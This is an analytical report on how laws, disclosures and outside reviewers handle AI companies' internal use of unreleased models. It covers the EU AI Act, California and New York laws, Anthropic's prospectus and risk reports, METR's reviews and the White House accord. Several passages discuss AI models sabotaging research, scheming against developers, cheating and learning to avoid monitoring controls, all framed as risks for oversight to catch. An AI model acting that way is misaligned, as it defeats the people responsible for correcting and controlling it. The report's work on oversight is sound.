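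The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a general-purpose model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must assess and reduce the risks from their models' development and use. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the act.

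Measure 7.1 of the Code is the rule most directly about AI use inside a company. Signatories must tell the European AI Office how a model has been used and how they expect it to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But this description goes in a Model Report, which is due when the company puts the model on the market, so the AI Office would usually learn how staff had used a model only at the end of the release gap. It might never receive a report on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release.

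It is unclear whether the act covers a model that only staff use. The act's scope provision mentions general-purpose models only in connection with "placing on the market". It covers AI systems both when a company places them on the market and when it puts them into service, which can include supplying them for its own use. Under Recital 97, part of the act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models, because staff normally use them with tools and connections to company infrastructure, which make them part of a system.

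The same recital also supports the opposite view. It would exempt a company's own model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as people's rights are not affected. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This favours covering the most powerful internal models, though a recital only guides interpretation. Delaney and colleagues conclude only that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use. They note that the Code's definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, and that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

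A company might also claim one of the act's research exemptions by arguing that a model that helps design its successor is doing research. Kwon and Casper reject this argument. One exemption covers systems built and used solely for scientific research, such as models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. Speeding up the development of a commercial product shouldn't qualify. The other covers research and testing before a system goes into use, so it shouldn't cover a system that already does useful work.

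Location may matter even if the broad interpretation is right, because the act refers to putting a system into service in the EU. A company could argue that a model used only by staff in San Francisco is not covered by the act until the company offers it to Europeans.

The EU's fines are much larger than the American ones. They can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to a press report that Mowshowitz quotes, so a fine in 2026 could reach about $138 million. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, so the maximum in 2027 will be at least $997 million.

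| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, with a link to New York | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
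| Main report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, about every three months | The same | Description of past and expected use in the Model Report, due at market release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public can read | Framework, and a report on each released model | The same | Summaries of the framework and Model Reports, where needed to address systemic risk |
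| What only authorities see | Internal-use summaries and incident reports | The same | Full frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports |
| Who receives the confidential reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

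### What the public can see so far

California's SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain one through a records request. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The state may share the summaries with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

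SB 53 requires the office to publish an annual report on critical safety incidents starting in 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. The act does not require a similar digest of the internal-use summaries. As of December 2026, New York's law was not yet in force, and neither state had required anyone to publish an internal-use summary or a digest of them.

Companies can choose to publish their own summaries. Charnock and colleagues suggest that they base public reports on the confidential ones and redact the sensitive parts, which would add little work. Even the confidential reports may lack detail, because companies have to send summaries of their assessments but not the test data, the methods or the logs of what their models did.

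### How internal models can escape the rules

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws are based on assumptions from the regulation of ordinary products, which a company develops, tests and then sells. AI already in use inside the company doesn't fit this sequence, and they find that it can escape oversight through gaps in scope, timing and information.

Their main criticism of the two state laws' scope is that neither defines "extensive" internal use. Whether use is extensive could depend on how many people use a model, for how long, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how heavily they rely on its output. If 20 researchers use a model for a month to run most of the experiments for its successor while 3,000 other employees use it to draft emails, it isn't obvious which use is more extensive.

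The effect of this gap may be smaller than they suggest. In SB 53, the word "extensively" applies to how a company reviews its safeguards before expanding internal use. The provision on internal-use summaries has no such threshold, so a company can't easily justify leaving out a model on the grounds that few people use it. It might more easily justify leaving out a model it hadn't assessed, because the act requires a summary only of "any assessment".

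Staff can keep changing an internal model between reports. The two states rely on regular summaries and on the company's own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The EU's Code requires an update when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined its case that the model is safe. In both systems, the company judges whether a change is important enough to report.

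A series of small changes can therefore go unreported. If a model's success rate on a dangerous task rises by two percentage points a week for twelve weeks, from 30% to 54%, no single week's change looks serious. A company that compares each version with the previous week's might never report the increase. A fairly simple solution is to compare each version with the last one the company fully assessed.

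Kwon and Casper argue that regulators often need to know that a law covers a company or model before they can demand details, but may need those details to find out whether it does. Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying would apply only once the model left the developer's custody.

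This is probably a bigger problem for identifying models than for identifying companies. Officials already know that OpenAI and Anthropic develop frontier AI, but they need some way to find out about a model that one of them has never mentioned. New York's register lists only the companies. Incident reports may reveal such a model, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Whether a model's release should trigger the duty

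The simplest rule would require a company to report at the time it releases a model. Most leading companies already publish a system card then, and a regulator could add questions about internal use to it. A release has a clear date, so a late report is easy to spot. Outsiders can also test the model and compare the results with what the company has written. Internal use, by contrast, may begin gradually, and companies would strongly resist describing a model to the public before deciding to sell it.

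But a release is often a bad time to ask for careful work, because staff are in a hurry and will be under pressure to finish any document that could delay the launch, whatever its quality. The model may also have been running inside the company for months by then, in which case the report comes too late to prevent harm from that use. A rule tied to release also doesn't cover models that a company never releases, and it could give companies another reason to keep a model internal. Charnock and colleagues add that a system card may leave out internal work unrelated to the model it describes.

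A fixed schedule avoids much of the rush and covers unreleased models, but a company may still release a model before the next report is due. Suppose a company reports every 91 days and starts using a model on a random day within that period. If it releases the model six weeks later, there is a 46% chance that a report falls due in between. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it, so a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after the announcement.

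Periodic reports also rely on earlier models as evidence about the safety of later ones. That works reasonably well if models improve gradually and the company's safeguards are stronger than the current model needs. If AI greatly speeds up research, a model could become too capable for its safeguards between reports. Companies would then have to report more often, while their staff had less time to write the reports.

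Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. Delaney and colleagues want a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. They would also let the length of a report depend on how much the risk has changed, so a company with little to add could mostly confirm its previous report. Both proposals let the company decide what counts as a significant change, which is a weakness. Charnock and colleagues' 90-day limit at least prevents a company from going indefinitely without reporting.

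Reports published at release would still be useful under either proposal, because they tell customers and independent testers about the model available to them. SB 53 already combines public reports at release with confidential summaries of internal use. Deciding what the confidential reports should contain is harder.

### What the proposed reports would contain

SB 53 and RAISE let companies decide what evidence to include in a summary. A company could write that it had assessed its internal models and found the risk low, without giving the number of users, the models' permissions or the share of the models' work that people checked. Charnock and colleagues have written a set of questions that such a summary would not adequately answer.

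| Category | What a company would disclose | Main objection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to those on sale, their scores on AI research tests, how their abilities differ, and their share of the computing used to run models internally | Competitors could infer research plans or the start of a training run |
| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they run without human steering, and the share of changes to training pipelines that an expert reviews | Competitors could copy methods, and light supervision could attract criticism |
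| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls, how the company has tried to defeat them, and results from tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers or models could learn how to avoid the controls |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, rules for staff, planned responses to worrying behaviour, and how often practices are reviewed | The answers could expose weak internal rules |

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies may not answer everything, so they give priority to four items:

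- the worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them;
- broadly, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- the safeguards on its internal models;
- the proportion of changes to its main training pipelines that a human expert reviews, and how.

The second item would give a regulator the company's own account of the release gap in capability, which outsiders now have to infer from leaks and announcements. The fourth would show how much humans still check some of the most sensitive work. Even together, the four items wouldn't establish whether AI writes 90% of a company's code or whether its researchers work four times as fast, and a company could answer them fully and still advertise an undefined percentage.

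Delaney and colleagues organise their report around two ways internal use could cause a disaster. An AI system could act harmfully on its own initiative, or an employee or contractor could misuse, steal or alter a model. For each, the company would report on means, motive and opportunity. The harms they consider are sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse such as weapons development, and theft of a model's weights.

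For an AI system, evidence on means would include its scores on research and software tests and measurements of how much it contributes to the company's actual research. Evidence on motive would come from tests that tempt the model to misbehave and records of real misbehaviour. Evidence on opportunity would cover what the model can access and who or what monitors it. A high score in one category doesn't determine the risk by itself. For example, a highly capable model with a record of cheating would be less dangerous in an isolated test than with permission to change its successor's training data.

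An employee's means depend on how much more help the internal model gives with dangerous tasks than a public one does. Motive covers staff vetting and past security violations. Opportunity covers access controls, the number of people at each level of access, and monitoring. A thief could use much of this information, so Delaney and colleagues would put it in a confidential annex for regulators. The evidence on AI misbehaviour would suit a public summary better.

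Their format would give authorities better evidence of automation than a bare statement that risk is low, because it includes measurements of AI's contribution to research. But a report can generally cover only the most capable or highest-risk internal model. If an older, safer model wrote most of a company's AI-written code, that work might not appear. The format also leaves out accidental failures, such as incorrect code from a model that can't do the task, although these affect whether internal use makes a company more productive.

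The two proposals could work together. Charnock and colleagues provide specific questions whose answers would be fairly easy to compare between companies, and Delaney and colleagues provide a way to argue from those answers to a conclusion about risk. A regulator would need common definitions to make much use of either proposal. Without them, one company might count an automated check followed by a human signature as expert review, while another might count only changes that an engineer had read line by line.

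### Costs, and the problem of verification

Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the beginning, when a company has to list its internal models and set up a reporting process. Later reports should cost less if the company can reuse test results and safety documents it already has. This is plausible for a company with a few major models, but less so for one whose staff constantly create new versions, because someone has to keep the list up to date. Charnock and colleagues didn't estimate the staff time or money involved.

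If every significant change requires a report, a company also has an incentive to rush the report or to avoid calling the change significant. Publishing details of safeguards could let a company defend weak safeguards by pointing to a competitor's weaker ones. Companies might also treat a list of recommended disclosures as the most they need to disclose, though Charnock and colleagues intend their list as a minimum.

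They also admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody can check its report. Requiring more detail helps only a little, because a false figure of 83% for expert review is no more reliable than a false "most". But an inspector can test a specific figure against the records, while a vague claim like "most" is much harder to disprove.

Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism in SB 53 or RAISE for checking whether a company's account matches its operations. An official who receives a summary can compare it with earlier ones, public incidents and accounts from employees, which might reveal a contradiction but can't confirm that the summary is true. SB 53's ban on misleading statements provides some deterrent, but the state would have to discover that a statement was misleading before it could enforce the ban.

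### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law gives investors a reason to look for false statements by letting them recover money. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on 1 June 2026 and announced the public version on 26 October, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Files S-1 With SEC For Proposed IPO*. It amended the filing on 2 November. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after it sold about 980 million of them at $83 each. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

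In the filing, Anthropic presents its use of Claude as a financial advantage. Business Standard reports that the monthly value of this use first exceeded the company's personnel costs in April 2026. Anthropic valued the use at the prices it charges customers and left share-based pay out of personnel costs. Both choices would tend to make the value exceed the costs sooner. For example, suppose a month's use is worth $110 million at customer prices but costs $50 million to provide, and staff receive $100 million in cash and $150 million in shares. By Anthropic's method, the value of the use exceeds personnel costs by $10 million. But staff cost the company $250 million when shares are included, five times what it costs to provide the AI.

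Anthropic disclosed both choices, so the comparison isn't necessarily misleading. It shows that staff use a great deal of AI, but not that the AI's work is worth as much as theirs, because a failed experiment can use as much computing as a successful one.

Infobae reports that Anthropic credits its internal use of Claude with improving its "compute multipliers", advances that let it train and run models with fewer resources. Anthropic considers these multipliers one of its greatest structural advantages. Business Standard quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it believes the computing power it devotes to internal use compounds its gains, "continuously accelerating our pace of development". Anthropic also says that using Claude in research, engineering, sales and operations accounts for some of its rapid growth in revenue relative to staff.

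In the risk section, Anthropic warns that because it uses its models to build later ones, flaws could carry over and be "difficult to detect or remediate", as CBS News quotes the filing. Both this warning and the one that capabilities may advance faster than safety work are evidence that Anthropic considers its internal use important enough to affect shareholders. Such warnings also protect the company, since investors who lose money because of a disclosed risk will find it harder to claim they were misled.

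Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for a materially false or misleading registration statement, usually without proof that it intended to deceive anyone, which is a lower bar than investors face under Rule 10b-5. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly. This gives them a strong personal reason to ask where a figure such as "more than 90%" came from.

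Damages can far exceed the penalties under the state AI laws. If a false statement caused a loss of $1 on each of the 980 million shares in the offering, damages could reach $980 million, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Investors would have to show that the false statement was material, and Anthropic could reduce the damages by proving that something else caused the fall in price.

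Some investors may also be unable to sue under Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that investors suing under that section must trace their shares to the registration statement they say was misleading. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees could sell some of their existing shares from the first day of trading. Open-market buyers may then struggle to prove that their shares came from the offering rather than from an employee, though they could still sue under Rule 10b-5, which has a stricter test.

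Anthropic's figure for AI-written code is less clearly defined in its prospectus, where the company faces greater liability, than in the paper it published in June, three days after submitting the confidential draft. The paper put Claude's share of merged code above 80% and explained the count in a footnote. Fortune (2026) reported the paper as news about how quickly AI was advancing. The prospectus gives more than 90% of "contributions" and doesn't define the term. A lawyer might prefer the vaguer wording because it is harder to prove false, so readers may not be able to interpret a figure even when it appears in a prospectus.

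As a listed company, Anthropic must now file regular reports with the SEC. No SEC rule specifically requires it to disclose AI's share of its code or research. But SEC guidance from 2020 asks companies that use a performance measure in management's discussion of their results to define it, explain how they calculate it and disclose important changes in the method. If Anthropic keeps reporting Claude's share in that discussion, the guidance gives the SEC grounds to ask what the company counts as a contribution and whether it uses the same method each year.

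## Voluntary reports and reviewers who are given access

AI companies voluntarily publish some information about their internal use of AI, and a few have let outsiders examine the evidence behind it. Anthropic has published the most and given outsiders the most access, so much of what outsiders know from these sources is about Anthropic.

### System cards and risk reports

Companies publish a system card when they release a model, so the card's passages on internal use mostly concern what that model could do for the company's own researchers. The staff surveys in Anthropic's cards are an example.

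Anthropic's risk reports also cover unreleased models. The company published one in February 2026 and a second in August, which is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes two internal models that Anthropic disclosed in the August report. "Model 1" was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and the later Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely, inside or outside the company. "Model 2" was for internal use only, and Anthropic called it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5".

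The size of Model 2's lead depends on the test. It was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress, though he suspects this understates the difference. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. A company can therefore have an internal model that is only slightly better in general but considerably better at building AI. Outsiders learned this from Anthropic itself, although the information was a month old when it appeared.

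The August report is less specific about how much code AI writes than the paper Anthropic published in June. Benzinga quotes the report as saying that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into production, whereas the paper gave a figure of more than 80%.

The risk report includes several embarrassing admissions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, mentions an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also disclosed that it had run agents with access to sensitive resources but without monitoring or restrictions. Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least this bad but had not expected the company to publish them all. He adds that his favourable view assumes Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst.

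Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. It kept the risk from automated research at "low", but according to ai.rud.is it is less confident in that rating, because its models now score too close to the top of its best tests for further improvement to be measured. Anthropic chooses the categories, defines the thresholds and assigns the ratings, and it reworded some thresholds between the two reports. Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, so he takes the ratings seriously but not literally.

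### The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, sent companies a questionnaire in 2025 that included three questions on internal use. Its table of answers from that November covers OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

One question was whether outside testers had finished their safety tests before or after the company deployed a model broadly to its own staff. Two of the five companies did not answer. One said the tests were finished before, and another, which appears to have been OpenAI, said after. The last chose "partial", meaning that outsiders had finished testing for three dangers beforehand: hacking ability, scheming against the developer, and a model's awareness of its own situation.

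The institute also asked what level of safety testing companies require before broad internal use. One company had no formal requirements, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI replied that models at the "Critical" level of its safety framework would need extra safeguards during development, whether or not it released them, and that it had no such models at the time. It did not say what it required for models below that level.

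The last question was about safeguards. One company said it logged everything staff sent to its models and everything the models produced, and kept the logs for at least 30 days. Another wrote that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach", which would be hard to check.

The companies gave these answers themselves, and nobody verified them. The unflattering ones are the most believable, since a company gains little by falsely claiming to have no formal requirements. The answers are more than a year old. OpenAI now says it requires an alignment evaluation before internal use, but its own staff could run that evaluation, so its answer about outside testers may not have changed.

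### METR's review of the February report

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) sets out the argument Anthropic made in its February report about the danger that AI could automate research. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other sciences because it understands that field best. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

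The most important claim was the one about entry-level researchers. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomous work, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and surrounding software.

METR received a confidential supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Anthropic also sent details of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes. METR could also draw on material from an earlier review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another report.

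The survey questions mattered most. The lowest probability an employee could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million. Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which few people would call very low.

Five of the 16 first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only the worrying answers can still bias a survey. If five people misread the question or changed their minds, some of the other eleven might have too, and asking them could have moved the result the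 other way.

One of the five never gave a direct answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who thought the model fell short. Its published statement that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold was therefore inaccurate. Readers of the public report could not have found this error, because it showed up only in the correspondence.

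METR also criticised the survey's framing. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a particular danger level, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see". Both could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer. METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option for a chance below 1%.

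Even a perfect survey would have left two objections. Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated earlier than other dangerous fields. It also treated full automation as the point where danger begins, but progress could become enormously faster even if people still chose the direction and AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but judged that the report did not adequately support it. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and customers had used the model for months without anyone credibly reporting that it had automated a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the original report.

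That second piece of evidence exists only because Anthropic had released the model. Outsiders can't have observed how Model 2 behaves in ordinary use, so reviewers would have to rely much more on the company's evidence or on their own tests. The review also excluded Mythos Preview, which staff had been using since February. METR published the review nine weeks after it officially began, and by then the model it covered was no longer the most capable one inside the company.

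METR's review has two versions because METR showed Anthropic its criticisms before publication. The original describes the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes two corrections that METR expected from Anthropic, one admitting that a respondent had never directly answered and one adding the word "modest" to the description of the software improvements. In that version, METR withdrew one significant criticism and one minor one. METR recommends reading the original. Publishing both lets readers see what Anthropic got wrong, which they could easily have missed if METR had reviewed only a corrected report.

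### Assessing the company instead of the model

In a broader assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used them. METR found that agents were doing significant engineering work at the companies, and could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement.

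This is better evidence of heavy internal use than an executive's remark, because METR combined what the companies told it with its own tests. It doesn't quantify that use. It also doesn't establish that Google and Meta had models far ahead of their products, since a company's most capable internal model may be one it already sells.

The assessment covered a set period, and METR thinks regular company-wide assessments are much more promising for this kind of risk than a report on each model at its release. The four companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw at any time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies had METR withhold information important to the report's conclusions.

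### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the industry to pace the development of its models and committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that people working inside one laboratory would carry its methods to another. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions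 and decided what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full texts but did redact confidential information.

By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its staff may share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thought the removals were justified, without revealing what was removed.

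None of the forbidden categories would obviously prevent METR from checking how many people use an unreleased model or how Anthropic calculates Claude's share of its code. Publishing the findings could be harder, because Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as commercially sensitive and redacted some of the evidence behind METR's October assessment.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information than METR but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.

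According to its *Updates*, METR published a review of the August risk report's misalignment section on 20 October and a review of its automated research section on 5 November. The second review came out 16 weeks after the last events the risk report covers, and by then Anthropic had released Opus 5.5.

One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing internal systems, and METR published the results on 22 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* noted in mid-October that OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan for embedded evaluators. OpenAI has since given access to some, including Apollo Research, on terms that restrict how Apollo can use what OpenAI employees tell it.

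### What makes a review credible

A company that chooses its reviewers can avoid the harshest ones, and if it also chooses the questions, it can steer even a harsh reviewer away from problems. Both Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for reviewers from company retaliation. Access can also be inadequate without any ill will. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time, which makes their work less rigorous.

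Anthropic could have vetoed METR's May review but did not, and it requested no redactions. It had let METR say publicly from the start that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. Subtler influence is harder to detect. RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers said the main conclusions remained, but a reader who mainly notices the tone could still get a different impression.

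Money is less of a problem for METR than for some other reviewers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies have given it free use of their models. Its donors committed about $71 million in six months. But METR depends on the companies for access, and they may not give access again to a reviewer that upsets them.

Faculty, a business of the consulting firm Accenture, has a weaker claim to independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named Faculty as its first embedded evaluator in September and will pay it directly for its work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial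 or operational dependence on it, a standard Faculty does not seem to meet.

The most important condition is probably whether the reviewer can choose the evidence. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. These sources are useful, but they all come from the company, and a reviewer doesn't know what is in the documents it wasn't given.

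Random sampling would deal with much of this. If a company says an expert reviewed all 4,000 changes to its training code in one quarter, but nobody looked at 200 of them, a reviewer who draws 60 changes at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200. If the company picks the 60, the chance can be zero. Sampling works badly for rare events. A random sample of 60 would include a single dangerous change among the 4,000 only 1.5% of the time. Sampling also requires a complete list of changes, and the reviewer would have to check separately that nothing is missing from it.

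In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He is probably right if they have to find every serious problem, but six people could easily check a sample of code changes or establish how Anthropic arrived at a figure of 90%.

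### How this compares with a financial audit

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. A financial audit is a closer comparison, because a company pays a private firm to check claims the company has made.

| | METR's May 2026 review | METR staff inside Anthropic | Audit of a US listed company |
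|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | A committee of independent directors |
| Who pays | METR's donors | METR's donors | The company |
| Standard for the claims | None in common use | None in common use | Accounting rules |
| Evidence | Documents, summaries and answers from Anthropic | Internal systems and staff, with three exclusions | Records the auditor selects, and confirmation from banks and customers |
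| Company's power over the result | Veto and redaction, neither used | Redaction in defined categories | None over the auditor's opinion |
| Who checks the reviewer | Nobody | Nobody | A public oversight board |

METR looks more independent than an auditor if one considers only who pays. Clients pay their auditors, but auditors also face rules, inspections and legal liability meant to keep them honest, and they still sometimes fail. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more in 2000 from its other work for the company than from the audit. US law has since barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit. Accenture's relationship with Anthropic would be hard to reconcile with that rule if it applied.

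The lack of a common standard may be the larger difference. An auditor can say that a revenue figure is wrong because accounting rules define revenue. No rule defines a "contribution" to a codebase or what it means for AI to lead a task, so a reviewer can at most say whether a company followed its own definition. In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its work on them was informal, was done under confidentiality agreements, and did not provide meaningful oversight. Its access has improved a great deal since then.

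### The outside auditor in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page voluntary document with four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it.

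The accord leaves most of the conditions for a credible review to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories are to meet and develop standards themselves. The four commitments do not prevent a company from hiring a business partner as its reviewer.

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an outside auditor and form the internal team by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Anthropic already had METR's staff in its offices, but the accord had not yet produced a public audit.

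The audits may not produce a public report. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments, under which the auditors assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" and report to the board committee. The commitments don't mention publication. An auditor with that assignment would have good reason to look closely at how staff use unreleased models, but no particular reason to check the company's public claims about how much of its code AI writes.
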